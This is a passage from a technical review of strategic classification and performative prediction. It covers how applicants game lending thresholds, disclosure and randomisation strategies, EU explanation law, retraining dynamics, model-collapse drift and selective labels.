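Milli and colleagues measure the inequality as a social gap, the difference between the two groups' social burdens. If one group's costs are κ times the other's and their qualified members have the same features, the gap is (κ − 1) times the low-cost group's burden. In the example κ is 2, and the gap grows from 0.05 at a threshold of 0.6 to 0.20 at 0.7 and 0.45 at 0.8. If we instead measure how well off qualified people end up, the low-cost group still does better, but the difference needn't keep growing, because people who give up lose only the value of the loan. The difference is 0.05 at a threshold of 0.6 and 0.10 at both 0.7 and 0.8.

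A gap can also arise when raising a score is equally hard for everyone but qualified people in one group tend to have lower scores. Suppose an employer counts grammatical errors in job applications because careless applicants make more of them. Qualified non-native speakers also make these errors, but for a different reason, so the employer underrates them. When it raises its threshold, they have to raise their scores by more than other qualified applicants to meet it.

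Milli and colleagues found this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Assuming that every point is equally hard to gain, they calculated that the extra burden on Black borrowers of reaching the lender's threshold grows as the threshold rises, and grows faster if points are harder for Black borrowers to gain. Because they assumed these difficulties rather than measuring them, the calculation doesn't show how large the extra burden actually is.

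### When a subsidy leaves people worse off

A lender could try to help the high-cost group by paying part of its costs. Suppose the lender uses a threshold of 0.6 and then offers to pay half. Both groups now pay 5 per unit, and a threshold of 0.7 classifies both perfectly, so the lender raises its threshold to 0.7. A high-cost applicant at 0.55, who used to pay 0.5 to reach 0.6, now pays 0.75 to reach 0.7, even with the subsidy. An applicant at 0.6 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.5. The low-cost group has to reach the higher threshold without a subsidy. No applicant in either group gains, and most of those affected lose. The lender gains if it values the added accuracy more than the money it spends on the subsidy.

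Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the lender chooses the subsidy that best serves its own interests. In one of their examples, raising a score costs less the higher the score already is. Without a subsidy, the lender's best threshold is 0.398, which classifies everyone in the high-cost group correctly. With subsidies allowed, the lender covers 44 percent of that group's costs and raises the threshold to 0.546. It now rejects qualified members of the group with starting scores between 0.3 and 0.348, and those it still accepts pay more than before. By their formulas, someone starting at 0.35 would pay 0.99 instead of 0.47.

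The higher threshold causes the harm, not the subsidy. If the lender in the first example had always used 0.7, paying half the high-cost group's costs would have let in its qualified members between 0.5 and 0.6 and halved what its other members paid. Hu and colleagues therefore advise lenders that offer a subsidy to keep classifying people as they did before. They also show that the lender and both groups can sometimes be better off if nobody can change their features. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 would then make no errors, and applicants would pay nothing.

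### Few lenders and strict thresholds

The models so far have one lender, which works out the best threshold. *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2026) instead simulates many institutions and many users, who don't know each other's plans and learn by copying whoever seems to be doing better. Each institution sets either a medium or a high threshold. Good users, who would repay, can apply as they are or make an effort to raise their scores. Bad users can fake their scores with little effort, or make a greater effort to improve and become able to repay. Institutions with a high threshold accept only good users who have made the effort to raise their scores.

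When users can fake their way past moderate thresholds, the simulation often settles into a state where institutions are strict, good users make extra effort to qualify, and bad users fake without success. If good users are common enough, it can also settle into a state where institutions set moderate thresholds and accept the fakers. Couto and colleagues then assume that institutions with moderate thresholds detect every fake. With 100 institutions and 100 users of each type, the population now spends almost all its time in the best state, where thresholds are moderate, good users need no extra effort, and bad users improve. With only 10 institutions and about the same total population, it spends about 14 percent of its time in the state where good users make extra effort. Accuracy hardly changes, so an institution that monitored only its error rate wouldn't notice the change.

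A bad policy can spread by accident more easily when there are few institutions. Once all of them are strict, good users start spending resources to raise their scores and bad users go back to faking. A moderate institution would then accept and reject the same people as a strict one, so no institution has a reason to relax. However, in one set of simulations with classifiers vulnerable to faking, overspending was most common with about 30 institutions and became rarer with fewer.

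The 14 percent figure depends heavily on how badly the simulated institutions learn. In the best state, a moderate institution earns 15 on average and a strict one earns nothing, but under the copying formula a moderate institution still switches 43 percent of the time when it compares itself with a strict one. With imitation this noisy, one strict newcomer among 10 institutions has roughly a 2 percent chance of eventually converting all the others, and among 100 it has practically none. Banks that compare profits more carefully should switch to the less profitable strategy less often. The result is a warning that detecting every fake doesn't guarantee moderate thresholds, not an estimate of how often borrowers in a concentrated market overpay.

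### Keeping the rule secret

Apart from Couto and colleagues' simulation, these results assume that applicants know the threshold exactly. If applicants didn't know it and didn't try to game it, the lender could keep it at 0.5 and accept exactly the qualified half, with no burden on anyone. The Kenyan experiment gives some support for secrecy, since disclosing the standard rule there raised its measured error by 23 percent. But secrecy can fail, as it did when Colombia's poverty score became known and people gamed it. If a secret threshold of 0.5 leaks, the lender gets 20 percent of its decisions wrong, whereas it would make no errors with a published threshold of 0.7.

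Hiding a classifier can reduce its accuracy even if the secret doesn't leak. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme and colleagues (2021) define the price of opacity as the deployer's error when it hides the classifier minus its error when it publishes the classifier. They assume that people who can't see the classifier learn about it from the features and decisions in past cases. According to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), Ghalme and colleagues were the first to show that this price can be positive, which means the deployer has lower error if it publishes.

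Suppose a lender keeps its threshold of 0.7 secret, and a qualified applicant who scores 0.55 knows of two past cases, a rejection at 0.55 and an acceptance at 0.71. She guesses that the threshold is halfway between them, pays to raise her score to 0.63, and is rejected. If the two cases had been a rejection at 0.69 and an acceptance at 0.91, she would have guessed 0.8 and given up, although she could have afforded to reach 0.7. She would have been accepted if the lender had published the threshold. The lender chose 0.7 on the assumption that qualified applicants would raise their scores to it, so when a wrong guess leaves them below 0.7, it rejects people it meant to accept.

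Secrecy can also widen the gap between groups, because some people know more past applicants than others do. Cohen and colleagues cite work by Bechavod and colleagues (2022) in which people may learn only from the scores of others like themselves, and unequal access to examples leads to unfair outcomes. In the example, a group that hears of few successful applicants would have to guess more, even if its members could raise their scores as easily as anyone else.

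*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a deployer that can change its classifier after every applicant. Applicants know all the earlier classifiers but not the current one, much as students may know a university's past cutoffs. Applicants respond to a weighted average of the earlier classifiers, with each one counting γ times as much as the one after it. If γ is near 0, almost all the weight is on the latest, and if γ is near 1, the weights are about equal.

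Shao and colleagues prove that hiding the current classifier can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), or by k, the largest number of feature combinations that people can change into the same one. The first factor, which is 10 when γ is 0.9, reflects how long applicants take to catch up with a change. For example, if a lender raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 without telling applicants, those who still aim for 0.5 will waste their money, and the lender will reject qualified people who would have paid to reach 0.7.

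The second factor arises because the deployer learns less from its mistakes when applicants have to guess the classifier. The standard assumption is that applicants who know the classifier and have no chance of getting in leave their features alone, so the deployer sees their natural features. If they have to guess, even applicants with no chance may change their features, and the deployer can't tell which of up to k possible sets of natural features each of them started with.

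These worst-case results apply to deployers that don't randomise, and assume that applicants arrive in the worst order for the deployer. They also assume that some classifier would make no mistakes if used throughout. A deployer that already had this classifier could keep using it, and past classifiers would then be an accurate guide to the current one. The results are therefore mainly a reason not to hide a rule while changing it often.

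### Telling people part of the rule

A deployer can also reveal true but incomplete information about its classifier. An employer might tell candidates that interviews will cover lists and binary trees, or a lender might say that it ignores collateral. Cohen and colleagues model this by assuming that all subjects start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible classifier is (a shared prior). The deployer announces a smaller set of classifiers that must include the one it uses. Subjects rule out the rest and choose the features with the best expected result, after accounting for the effort or money needed to change them.

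Suppose the lender with only the low-cost group has set its threshold at 0.6, and applicants initially think that 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are equally likely.

- If the lender publishes the threshold, everyone above 0.4 gets in, and 10 percent of its decisions are wrong.
- If it says nothing, moving up to 0.6 improves an applicant's chances by only a fifth. Only people within 0.04 of it will pay, so the lender rejects qualified people between 0.5 and 0.56, and 6 percent of its decisions are wrong.
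- If it says that the threshold is either 0.6 or 0.7, reaching 0.6 is worth 0.5. Qualified people will pay that much and unqualified people won't, because it would cost them more than 0.5. The lender makes no errors.

The partial announcement is as accurate as publishing a threshold of 0.7, and qualified people spend half as much on average. Some of that money is wasted, because applicants between 0.6 and 0.7 pay to reach 0.7 when they would have got in anyway.

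But this works only if applicants hold the right beliefs about the threshold. The calculation uses Cohen and colleagues' assumption that someone with two equally good options takes the cheaper one. If applicants thought the threshold was 80 percent likely to be 0.6, unqualified people above 0.44 would pay to reach 0.6 and be approved. If they thought 0.7 was more likely, the lender would still make no errors, but qualified people would spend as much as if the lender had published a threshold of 0.7. A lender could find out what applicants believe by asking a sample of them before announcing anything.

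In this example the lender could have matched the accuracy by publishing a different threshold, but that isn't always possible. Cohen and colleagues describe a case in which two-thirds of applicants are qualified and the rest can imitate them, though doing so uses up 75% of the value of being accepted. The best classifier to publish accepts everyone who looks qualified, so all the unqualified applicants imitate the qualified ones and a third of the decisions are wrong. Suppose the deployer uses this classifier but announces only that it uses either this one or one that rejects everybody, and applicants think the two are equally likely. Imitation then offers only a 50% chance of acceptance, which is too low to be worthwhile, so nobody imitates and every decision is correct.

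Finding the best announcement is NP-hard if subjects can have any prior. Cohen and colleagues give an exact solution for scores on a single scale when subjects consider every threshold in a range equally likely, and an efficient algorithm when there is a finite list of equally likely thresholds. Other researchers make different assumptions about what subjects know, and Podimata notes that none of their models has become standard. A result from one of these models may not hold if a deployer's applicants know more or less than the model assumes.

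Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, apply partial disclosure to fairness constraints, such as a requirement to accept two groups at the same rate. Earlier work had shown that when a constraint is public, gaming by the better-off group can leave a wider gap between groups than having no constraint. Hiding the constraint avoids this but, according to their analysis, leads the deployer to reject more qualified people and raises everyone's costs. They propose publishing a list of possible constraints without revealing which one applies, and report that this produces smaller gaps between groups and more acceptances of qualified people than full secrecy or full publication. But subjects in their model apply repeatedly and update their beliefs after each decision, and according to one of their theorems, subjects eventually work out the true constraint. Partial disclosure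 should then end up much like full publication, so its protection against gaming may not last.

### Randomised decisions

A lender can publish everything and still discourage gaming if it accepts some applicants at random. Suppose it rejects everyone below 0.4, accepts everyone above 0.6, and in between accepts with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1. The probability rises by 5 per unit of score, which exactly offsets the effort of raising the score by a unit, so gaming brings no net gain. If the probability rose slightly more slowly, gaming would bring a net loss. Applicants know the probability of acceptance at every score but not the result of their own draw.

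This rule misjudges 5 percent of applicants, half of them unqualified people accepted by chance and half qualified people rejected by chance. A published threshold of 0.7 misjudges nobody in the low-cost group, but the group's qualified members spend 0.1 per applicant to be accepted. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and spending by qualified people counts in full, the randomised rule loses 0.05 per applicant and the threshold loses 0.1. The high-cost group has even less reason to game the randomised rule, so that rule treats both groups alike, but the threshold rejects a fifth of the high-cost group's qualified members.

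Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show that the best rule has to be randomised if the aim is to maximise accuracy minus what qualified people spend. In many natural cases, nobody changes their features under this rule. But it is hard to sustain, because if nobody games, the lender knows that an applicant with a score of 0.55 is qualified and would rather accept her than leave it to chance. Applicants who expect this will start gaming again.

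Adding noise to the score can solve this problem, and Braverman and Garg show that it sometimes improves both accuracy and fairness. Suppose the lender sees each score with a random error between -0.1 and 0.1, with all values equally likely, and accepts anyone who appears to score above 0.5. Applicants then have the same chances of acceptance as under the randomised rule. The lender now has no reason to depart from its threshold, because someone who appears to score above 0.5 is more likely than not to be qualified. An outside body that produces the scores, such as a credit bureau or an examination board, could in principle add the noise on purpose, but it would have to prevent applicants from reapplying until they got a favourable error.

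### What the law requires deployers to explain

Cohen and colleagues mention the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as one reason institutions obscure their models, since it protects personal data. But the GDPR also limits secrecy. If an organisation makes decisions with legal or similarly serious effects solely by automated means, Articles 13 and 14 have required it since May 25, 2018 to tell people so when it collects or obtains their data. It must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. Article 15 gives people a right to the same information on request.

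The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted these duties fairly broadly. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Organisations don't have to disclose the algorithm, and handing over a complex formula isn't enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's.

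Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk AI systems and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. These include systems used for credit scoring of individuals, school admissions and eligibility for public benefits. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR articles, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output.

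It is less clear when this right takes effect. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 for it and for most duties concerning high-risk systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December 2027 date applies to uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that its date has not moved, but it covers only systems that the postponed chapter classifies as high-risk. A lender that waits until December 2027 to prepare explanations is therefore taking a legal risk, and the GDPR's duties apply in the meantime.

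None of these provisions requires a lender to publish its threshold. But in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the court suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result might be an adequate explanation. An applicant rejected at 0.55 could then learn that 0.7 would have been enough, and could tell others. A lender in the EU should therefore test how its rule performs when applicants know roughly where the threshold is, even if it never intends to publish the threshold.

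## Retraining on data that the model has changed

When people game a model, most deployers retrain it from time to time, according to Björkegren and colleagues, but people then respond to the new version too. Economists studied the simplest version of this problem, with a single public forecast instead of a model, long before machine learning.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because a forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described. Two replies appeared in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani about prices and one by Herbert Simon about elections (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). Both showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it continuously, meaning that a tiny change in the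 forecast never makes the outcome jump.

The proof for a single number is short. Let ŷ be the forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome after publication, both between 0 and 1. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the difference R(ŷ) − ŷ starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. The difference can't jump, so it must equal zero at some forecast, and a forecaster who publishes that forecast will be right.

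Suppose a candidate would get 58 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a published forecast puts her above 50 percent, some of her supporters decide they don't need to vote, and she loses a third of a point for every point the forecast is above 50. If a pollster publishes 58 percent, she gets 55.3 percent. If the pollster publishes 56 percent, she loses 2 points and gets exactly 56.

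The argument fails if a small change in the forecast can make the outcome jump. Suppose a candidate's supporters stay home when the forecast gives her more than 50 percent, so that she gets 45 percent, and turn out otherwise, so that she gets 55 percent. Then no forecast can come true. The 1954 proofs also don't explain how to find the right forecast when the forecaster doesn't know R.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, addresses both problems for models that make a prediction about each person. An online algorithm predicts one case at a time, observes the outcome, and adjusts itself before the next case. After n cases, the deployer has n versions of the model. For each new case it picks one of them at random and uses its prediction. Perdomo proves that the resulting predictions p satisfy

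|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ a small error

for every test c in a list chosen beforehand. If c is 1 for first-time borrowers and 0 for everyone else, for example, the average prediction for first-time borrowers has to match the share who repay. Predictions that pass a whole list of such tests are called multicalibrated. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as in ordinary supervised learning, and outcomes may respond to predictions as abruptly as they like.

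In the election example, the pollster can get around the jump by tossing a coin to decide whether to publish 50.0 or 50.1 percent. The candidate then gets 55 or 45 percent, respectively. The average forecast almost equals the average outcome, although each forecast is about 5 points off. A test could detect these errors only by treating 50.0 and 50.1 very differently, and the algorithm that Perdomo uses to illustrate the result covers only tests that vary continuously with the forecast. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the one from 1954, where the published number itself came true.

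Perdomo's result also assumes that predictions change only outcomes, not features. This assumption fits a hospital that predicts heart disease from a patient's age and smoking history, but not a lender whose applicants type in their own surnames, because they can change how they type them.

Perfectly calibrated predictions can still be worthless. Suppose a bank's predictions are completely self-fulfilling, so that a borrower whose predicted chance of repaying is p does repay with probability p. The bank can then predict 50 percent for everyone, and its repayment records will always be consistent with that prediction. But its squared error is 0.25, the highest possible in this example, and its predictions don't distinguish one borrower from another. If it predicted 100 percent for everyone, they would all repay and the error would be zero. Perdomo proves that such predictions can pass every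 test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) extended the question from forecasts to trained models, and to data in which both features and outcomes may respond to the model. In the paper, θ stands for a model's parameters, such as its feature weights, and the distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying that model. In the basic theory, this distribution depends only on the model currently deployed, not on earlier ones.

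Sensitivity measures how strongly the data respond to the model. The map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two sets of parameters. W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if applicants raise a feature by a quarter of its weight in the score, increasing the weight by 1 raises everyone's feature by another 0.25, so ε is 0.25. If nobody responds to the model, ε is zero.

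A model is stable if, on the data that results from using it, no other model has a lower error, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that results from its own use. A stable model may not be optimal, because a different model could have a lower error on the data that would result from using that model instead.

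Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin flip, which we can read as whether an applicant repays a loan. Each applicant has a feature x, which is 1 if she has savings and −1 if she doesn't. The model predicts that she will repay with probability ½ + θx, but the true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)x. Here μ is how strongly savings would predict repayment if the predictions had no effect. The term εθ is there because the prediction itself affects repayment, perhaps by getting her a lower interest rate when her predicted probability is higher.

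Suppose μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.25, and the lender starts with θ = 0, so it predicts 50 percent for everybody. In its records, 60 percent of savers and 40 percent of the others repay, so retraining gives θ = 0.1. The new predictions raise repayment among savers to 62.5 percent, so the next retraining gives 0.125, and the one after that gives 0.131. With further retraining, θ approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.133. At that point the model predicts that 63.3 percent of savers will repay, which matches the share who do.

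If savers and non-savers are equally common, the expected squared error of a deployed model is

¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is 0.2322 for the stable model. The lowest error is 0.2300, at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2. The optimal model predicts that 70 percent of savers will repay, but only 65 percent do. It still has the lower error because its bolder predictions push repayment rates further from 50 percent, which makes outcomes less uncertain. This is steering, since the lender reduces its error by changing borrowers instead of learning more about them.

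The lender can't discover the optimal model (θ = 0.2) from records collected under the stable one (θ = 0.133). In those records 63.3 percent of savers repay, so the optimal model's prediction of 70 percent looks too high, and its error on them is 0.2367. Collecting more of these records only makes the lender more certain that 0.2 is worse than 0.133. If the lender deployed 0.2 anyway, savers' repayment would rise to 65 percent, and the next routine retraining would cut θ to 0.15.

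Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. They point out that the deployer can easily check stability by refitting the model to current data and seeing whether the error falls. The deployer can't check optimality this way, because current data generally contain no information about the errors that other models would make once deployed.

### When retraining settles

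Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

In this theorem, γ and β are properties of the loss function, which measures error. They don't refer to gaming ability or feature weights. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the model's parameters change, so a high γ means the error rises quickly as the parameters move away from their best values. The constant β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Retraining therefore settles if people respond weakly, if the error rises quickly away from the best parameters, or if moving a data point has little effect on the fit.

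The proof shows that retraining brings any two models closer together, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain.

1. Take two models a distance d apart. By the definition of sensitivity, the data they produce are at most εd apart.
2. Retrain on both sets of data. The second retrained model is the best fit to the second set, so the slope of the average loss there is zero. On the first set, the slope at the same model is then at most βεd.
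3. Because the loss curves by at least γ, the slope at a distance r from the best fit to the first set is at least γr. The two retrained models are therefore at most (εβ/γ)d apart.
4. If εβ/γ is less than 1, the gap shrinks by at least this factor every time. Successive versions of one model also get closer and closer, so they settle at a point that retraining leaves unchanged.

In the loan example, only outcomes respond to the model, and γ and β are both 2, so retraining settles on a stable model if ε is below 1. Each retraining reduces the distance to the stable model to a quarter of what it was, from 0.133 to 0.033, 0.008 and then 0.002.

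Predictions can also push outcomes in the opposite direction, as when a traffic app predicts a clear road and drivers crowd onto it. If the effect is −0.5 instead of 0.25, retraining gives 0.1, 0.05 and 0.075, and converges to 0.067 while alternating above and below it. The optimal value is then 0.05, which makes the optimal model more cautious than the stable one.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may fail to settle if any of the theorem's assumptions doesn't hold. They also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when responses are weak and the loss is well behaved. In the loan example with ε = 0.05, the stable model is 0.105 and the optimal one is 0.111. Their errors differ by only about 0.00003, so a deployer would gain almost nothing by looking for the optimum. But the theorem is of limited use as a check before deployment, because few deployers know ε, and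 the loss for models such as neural networks generally isn't strongly convex.

Repeated retraining can also converge when people game the model. If the lender from the muddled-information example uses a weight w and refits it to the resulting records, the new weight is 2/(1 + w²/16). Starting from 2, successive refits give 1.6, 1.72 and 1.69, and converge to the stable weight of about 1.7.

If the feature were eight times easier to change, the refitted weight would be 2/(1 + 4w²). A weight of 2 then causes so much uneven gaming that refitting cuts it to 0.12. Hardly anybody games the feature at that weight, so it looks reliable again, and the next refit raises the weight to 1.90. Eventually the weight alternates between 1.87 and 0.13. Each time the lender returns to 1.87, it estimates from its records an error of 0.27, not counting noise that no model can predict, but the actual error is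 48.5. The error would be 2.6 at the stable weight of 0.69, but retraining doesn't reach it. In examples of this kind, retraining settles only if the stable weight is more than half the weight that fits natural behaviour.

### A thousand retrainings

The three-feature simulation in which least squares did badly also shows what happens over many retrainings. Björkegren and colleagues first reported it in their 2020 preprint on Kenya. The simulated outcome depends mostly on the first feature, which is also the easiest to change. Some people find gaming ten times as easy as others, and everyone responds fully to each new rule before the next retraining. Björkegren and colleagues later changed the simulation's parameters, so the August 2026 appendix gives different figures. The 2025 manuscript also gives the errors when each retraining uses only the latest data. The table shows each rule's squared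 error once people have responded to it.

| Rule in use | 2020, all past data | 2026, all past data | 2025, latest data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 3,961 | 4,198 | 4,198 |
| After 1 retraining | 626 | 1,491 | 1,491 |
| After 2 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 4,215 |
| After 3 | 4.4 | 8.55 | 1,488 |
| After 1,000 | 1.96 | 7.19 | 8,401 |
| Robust rule, no retraining | 1.94 | 6.86 | 6.86 |

In both versions, when the deployer keeps all past data, the first retrained rule is still terrible, the second is tolerable, and later ones improve slowly. After a thousand retrainings, the rule is still worse than the robust rule, by 1 percent in the 2020 version and 5 percent in the later one.

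The lowest errors are higher in the later version, probably because a random half of the population is good at gaming. In the 2020 version, the people who were good at gaming were those with high natural values of the first feature, so gaming carried some information about the outcome.

A rule retrained on only the latest data never settles. The weight on the first feature initially alternates between 3.01 and −0.02. After a thousand retrainings the swings are wider, and an error of 8,401 is followed by one of 1,101. As in the example with one weight, the feature looks trustworthy whenever the rule isn't using it, because nobody has a reason to change it. Retraining on the latest data therefore tends to bring back the features that people gamed before the last update.

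This does not show up in accuracy on the training data. The first retrained rule has an error of 1.9 on the data used to fit it and 1,491 in use. When the deployer keeps all past data, the two errors soon converge, reaching 8.95 and 8.55 after three retrainings. A deployer can record both errors for every version, and a large difference suggests that people are still responding strongly to changes in the rule.

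For a less extreme case, Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining with the manipulation costs from their experiment, using LASSO and only the latest data. The retrained rules came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The deterioration was small for income, but the rule for intelligence eventually did worse than it had before any retraining. Whether a deployer concludes that retraining works might therefore depend on how many rounds it runs.

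### How far to move and how often

A deployer that can't estimate how hard features are to manipulate can still make retraining safer by moving only part of the way to each refitted model. If the lender with the easily manipulated feature moves its weight halfway each time, the weight goes from 2 to 1.06, 0.71 and 0.69, and no longer swings. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a related method called repeated gradient descent, in which the deployer takes one small step towards a better fit and then collects new data. They find that this method shares many of the good properties of full retraining.

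Penalising large weights also helps, because it adds curvature to the loss and so raises γ. Suppose the same lender adds w² to the squared error it minimises. The refitted weight becomes 2/(2 + 4w²), and retraining slowly settles at 0.59. The error there is 2.47, which to two decimals is the lowest any weight can achieve. By luck, this penalty shrinks the weight by almost exactly the right amount. With a much larger penalty, retraining would also settle, but at a weight too low to make good use of the feature.

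The right pace for retraining also depends on how quickly people respond. The basic theory assumes that the data fully reflect a new model before the next retraining, but real applicants may take months to hear about a rule. Suppose that each month applicants move halfway from their current behaviour towards their best response to the current weight. If the lender whose feature is easy to change starts again at a weight of 2 and retrains every month, its weight goes to 0.40, 0.68 and then 0.69. The slow response has the same effect as a partial update, because no month's records reflect a full reaction to one extreme weight. If the lender waited for everyone to adapt fully before each retraining, the weight would again swing between 1.87 and 0.13.

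Lenders have to wait for repayments, which can limit the benefit of frequent retraining. If the same lender retrains every month on records that are six months old, it keeps reacting to behaviour that has since changed, and the swings return. A lender facing this delay could retrain monthly but change the model less each time.

A bad model can also look good at first if applicants adapt slowly. In the month when the lender introduces a weight of 2, applicants still behave naturally and the model is as accurate as it was in testing. Once they have fully adapted, its error is 64. The lender would need to know how quickly applicants adapt before treating a good first month as evidence that the model works.

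The choice of data matters as much as the timing. In the table, keeping all past data prevents the endless swings because the records always include some from periods when people gamed the first feature. But early records can also slow a model's approach to a stable weight. If the lender with the feature that is easy to game pools all its records since launch, with a separate intercept for each version, the feature's weight goes from 2 to 0.12, 0.22, 0.31, 0.39 and 0.45. It moves slowly toward the stable weight of 0.69 because the heavy gaming of the first round affects every later fit. Dropping the first round would speed this up, but a lender that drops too much is back to using only the latest data.

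Starting from a better rule also helps. In the 2020 preprint, Björkegren and colleagues fitted a robust rule with deliberately wrong manipulation costs, doubling every cost and ignoring how changing one feature affects the cost of changing another. The rule's error was 10.8 when people responded to it, and two retrainings on all past data reduced that to 4.4 and then 2.5. A deployer that began with ordinary least squares would have had errors of 3,961 and 626 before reaching single figures. Even a rough guess at manipulation costs can therefore help more than several rounds of retraining, because people bear the consequences of every bad version.

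### Looking for a better model than the stable one

Retraining ignores information that the deployer often has about how the model changes outcomes. In the loan example, 60 percent of savers repaid when θ was 0, and 62.5 percent did when it was 0.1. Raising θ by 0.1 therefore raised repayment by 2.5 points, which gives an ε of 0.25. An analyst can then calculate the optimal model, 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, without deploying it. Routine retraining uses the same records but only fits the model to the latest repayment rates. To compare versions, a lender has to store the model version in use with each record.

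The comparison needs a lot of data because it relies on a small difference in repayment rates. To estimate ε with a standard error of 0.05, the lender needs about 20,000 loans under each version. Even then, the true value could easily be from 0.15 to 0.35. If the lender acted on an estimate of 0.15, it would deploy 0.143 and have an error of 0.2316, slightly better than the stable model's 0.2322. If it acted on an estimate of 0.35, it would deploy 0.333 and have a much worse error of 0.2389. It can gain at most 0.0022 over the stable model, so it should lean towards the low end of its estimates or keep the stable model.

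The calculation also assumes that repayment responds linearly and that nothing else changed between the two versions. A recession in the second period would look like an effect of the model. The lender can avoid this confusion by randomly assigning the two versions to applicants in the same month, as long as each applicant's repayment depends only on her own prediction. If applicants respond to a published rule, the lender would have to announce different rules to different groups, as in the brownfield version of the Kenyan method.

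Perdomo describes a similar split between algorithms. Online algorithms that aim for calibration lead to stable models. An earlier method by Kim and Perdomo (2023) finds optimal models by learning how outcomes respond to decisions, but only for binary outcomes and a finite set of decisions. Both approaches assume that features stay fixed, so neither solves the lender's problem with gaming.

### Language models trained on their own output

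Language models learn to predict the next word of a text, and developers train them largely on text from the web. Some of that text now comes from earlier language models, so new models train partly on their predecessors' output even if nobody is trying to game anything.

In a much simplified example, a model only has to learn how often a phrase occurs. Suppose people use the phrase in one sentence out of 1,000, and each new model trains on 1,000 sentences that the previous one wrote. On average, the new model uses the phrase as often as its predecessor did. In the terms of the loan example, ε is 1 and μ is 0, so every frequency is stable. Chance errors build up because nothing corrects them back towards human usage. At the human rate, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 percent chance of not containing the phrase, and if that happens, no later model will use it.

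How errors accumulate depends on which data developers keep. Suppose the first model trains on 1,000 human sentences, and we measure later models' errors against the variance of its estimate.

| Training data for each later model | Variance of the hundredth model's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 sentences from the previous model | 95 times the first model's |
| 900 from the previous model and 100 new human ones | about 5 times |
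| All earlier training data plus 1,000 from the previous model | less than 1.65 times |

When people write a tenth of the data, ε is effectively 0.9, so each retraining closes a tenth of the gap between the model's usage and human usage. The last row has the smallest errors, even though human sentences make up only 1 percent of the hundredth model's data. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total than the one before, so its chance errors have less effect.

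Real language models generalise from related phrases, which a simple frequency count can't do, so rare expressions may survive longer than these figures suggest. People also choose which outputs to publish. If they mostly post the ones they find agreeable, web text will drift toward them, and a larger sample won't correct it. Keeping the original human text in the training data limits both kinds of drift, but only new human text can teach a model how usage has changed since then.

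## Allowing for the effects of the model's own decisions

A deployer's own decisions can change a model's accuracy after launch, and the deployer may mistake this effect for gaming and drop a useful feature. A deployer that overlooks the effect may keep using a model that does harm.

### Outcomes the lender never sees

A lender's records contain repayment outcomes only for the applicants it accepted, a problem known as selective labels. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) notes that employers see job performance only for the people they hire, and courts see reoffending only among the prisoners they release.

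Selective labels can make a good feature look useless. In the earlier example, a lender has 1,000 applicants, half of whom list their contacts with surnames. Of those who do, 95 percent would repay, compared with 75 percent of the others. The lender accepts everyone who lists surnames. A loan officer interviews the rest and approves 100 of them, of whom 95 repay. The records now show that 95 percent of borrowers in both groups repaid, so a model retrained on them gives surnames no weight. If the lender then accepts everybody, its default rate rises from 5 to 15 percent.

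This looks like gaming to the lender because a feature that used to predict repayment no longer does. Comparing repayment within each group helps distinguish gaming from the effects of the lender's own decisions. When 300 applicants typed in surnames to get a loan, repayment among those with surnames fell from 95 to 87.5 percent. Here it stays at 95 percent. Repayment appears to change only among those without surnames, because the lender sees only the borrowers its officer picked from that group.

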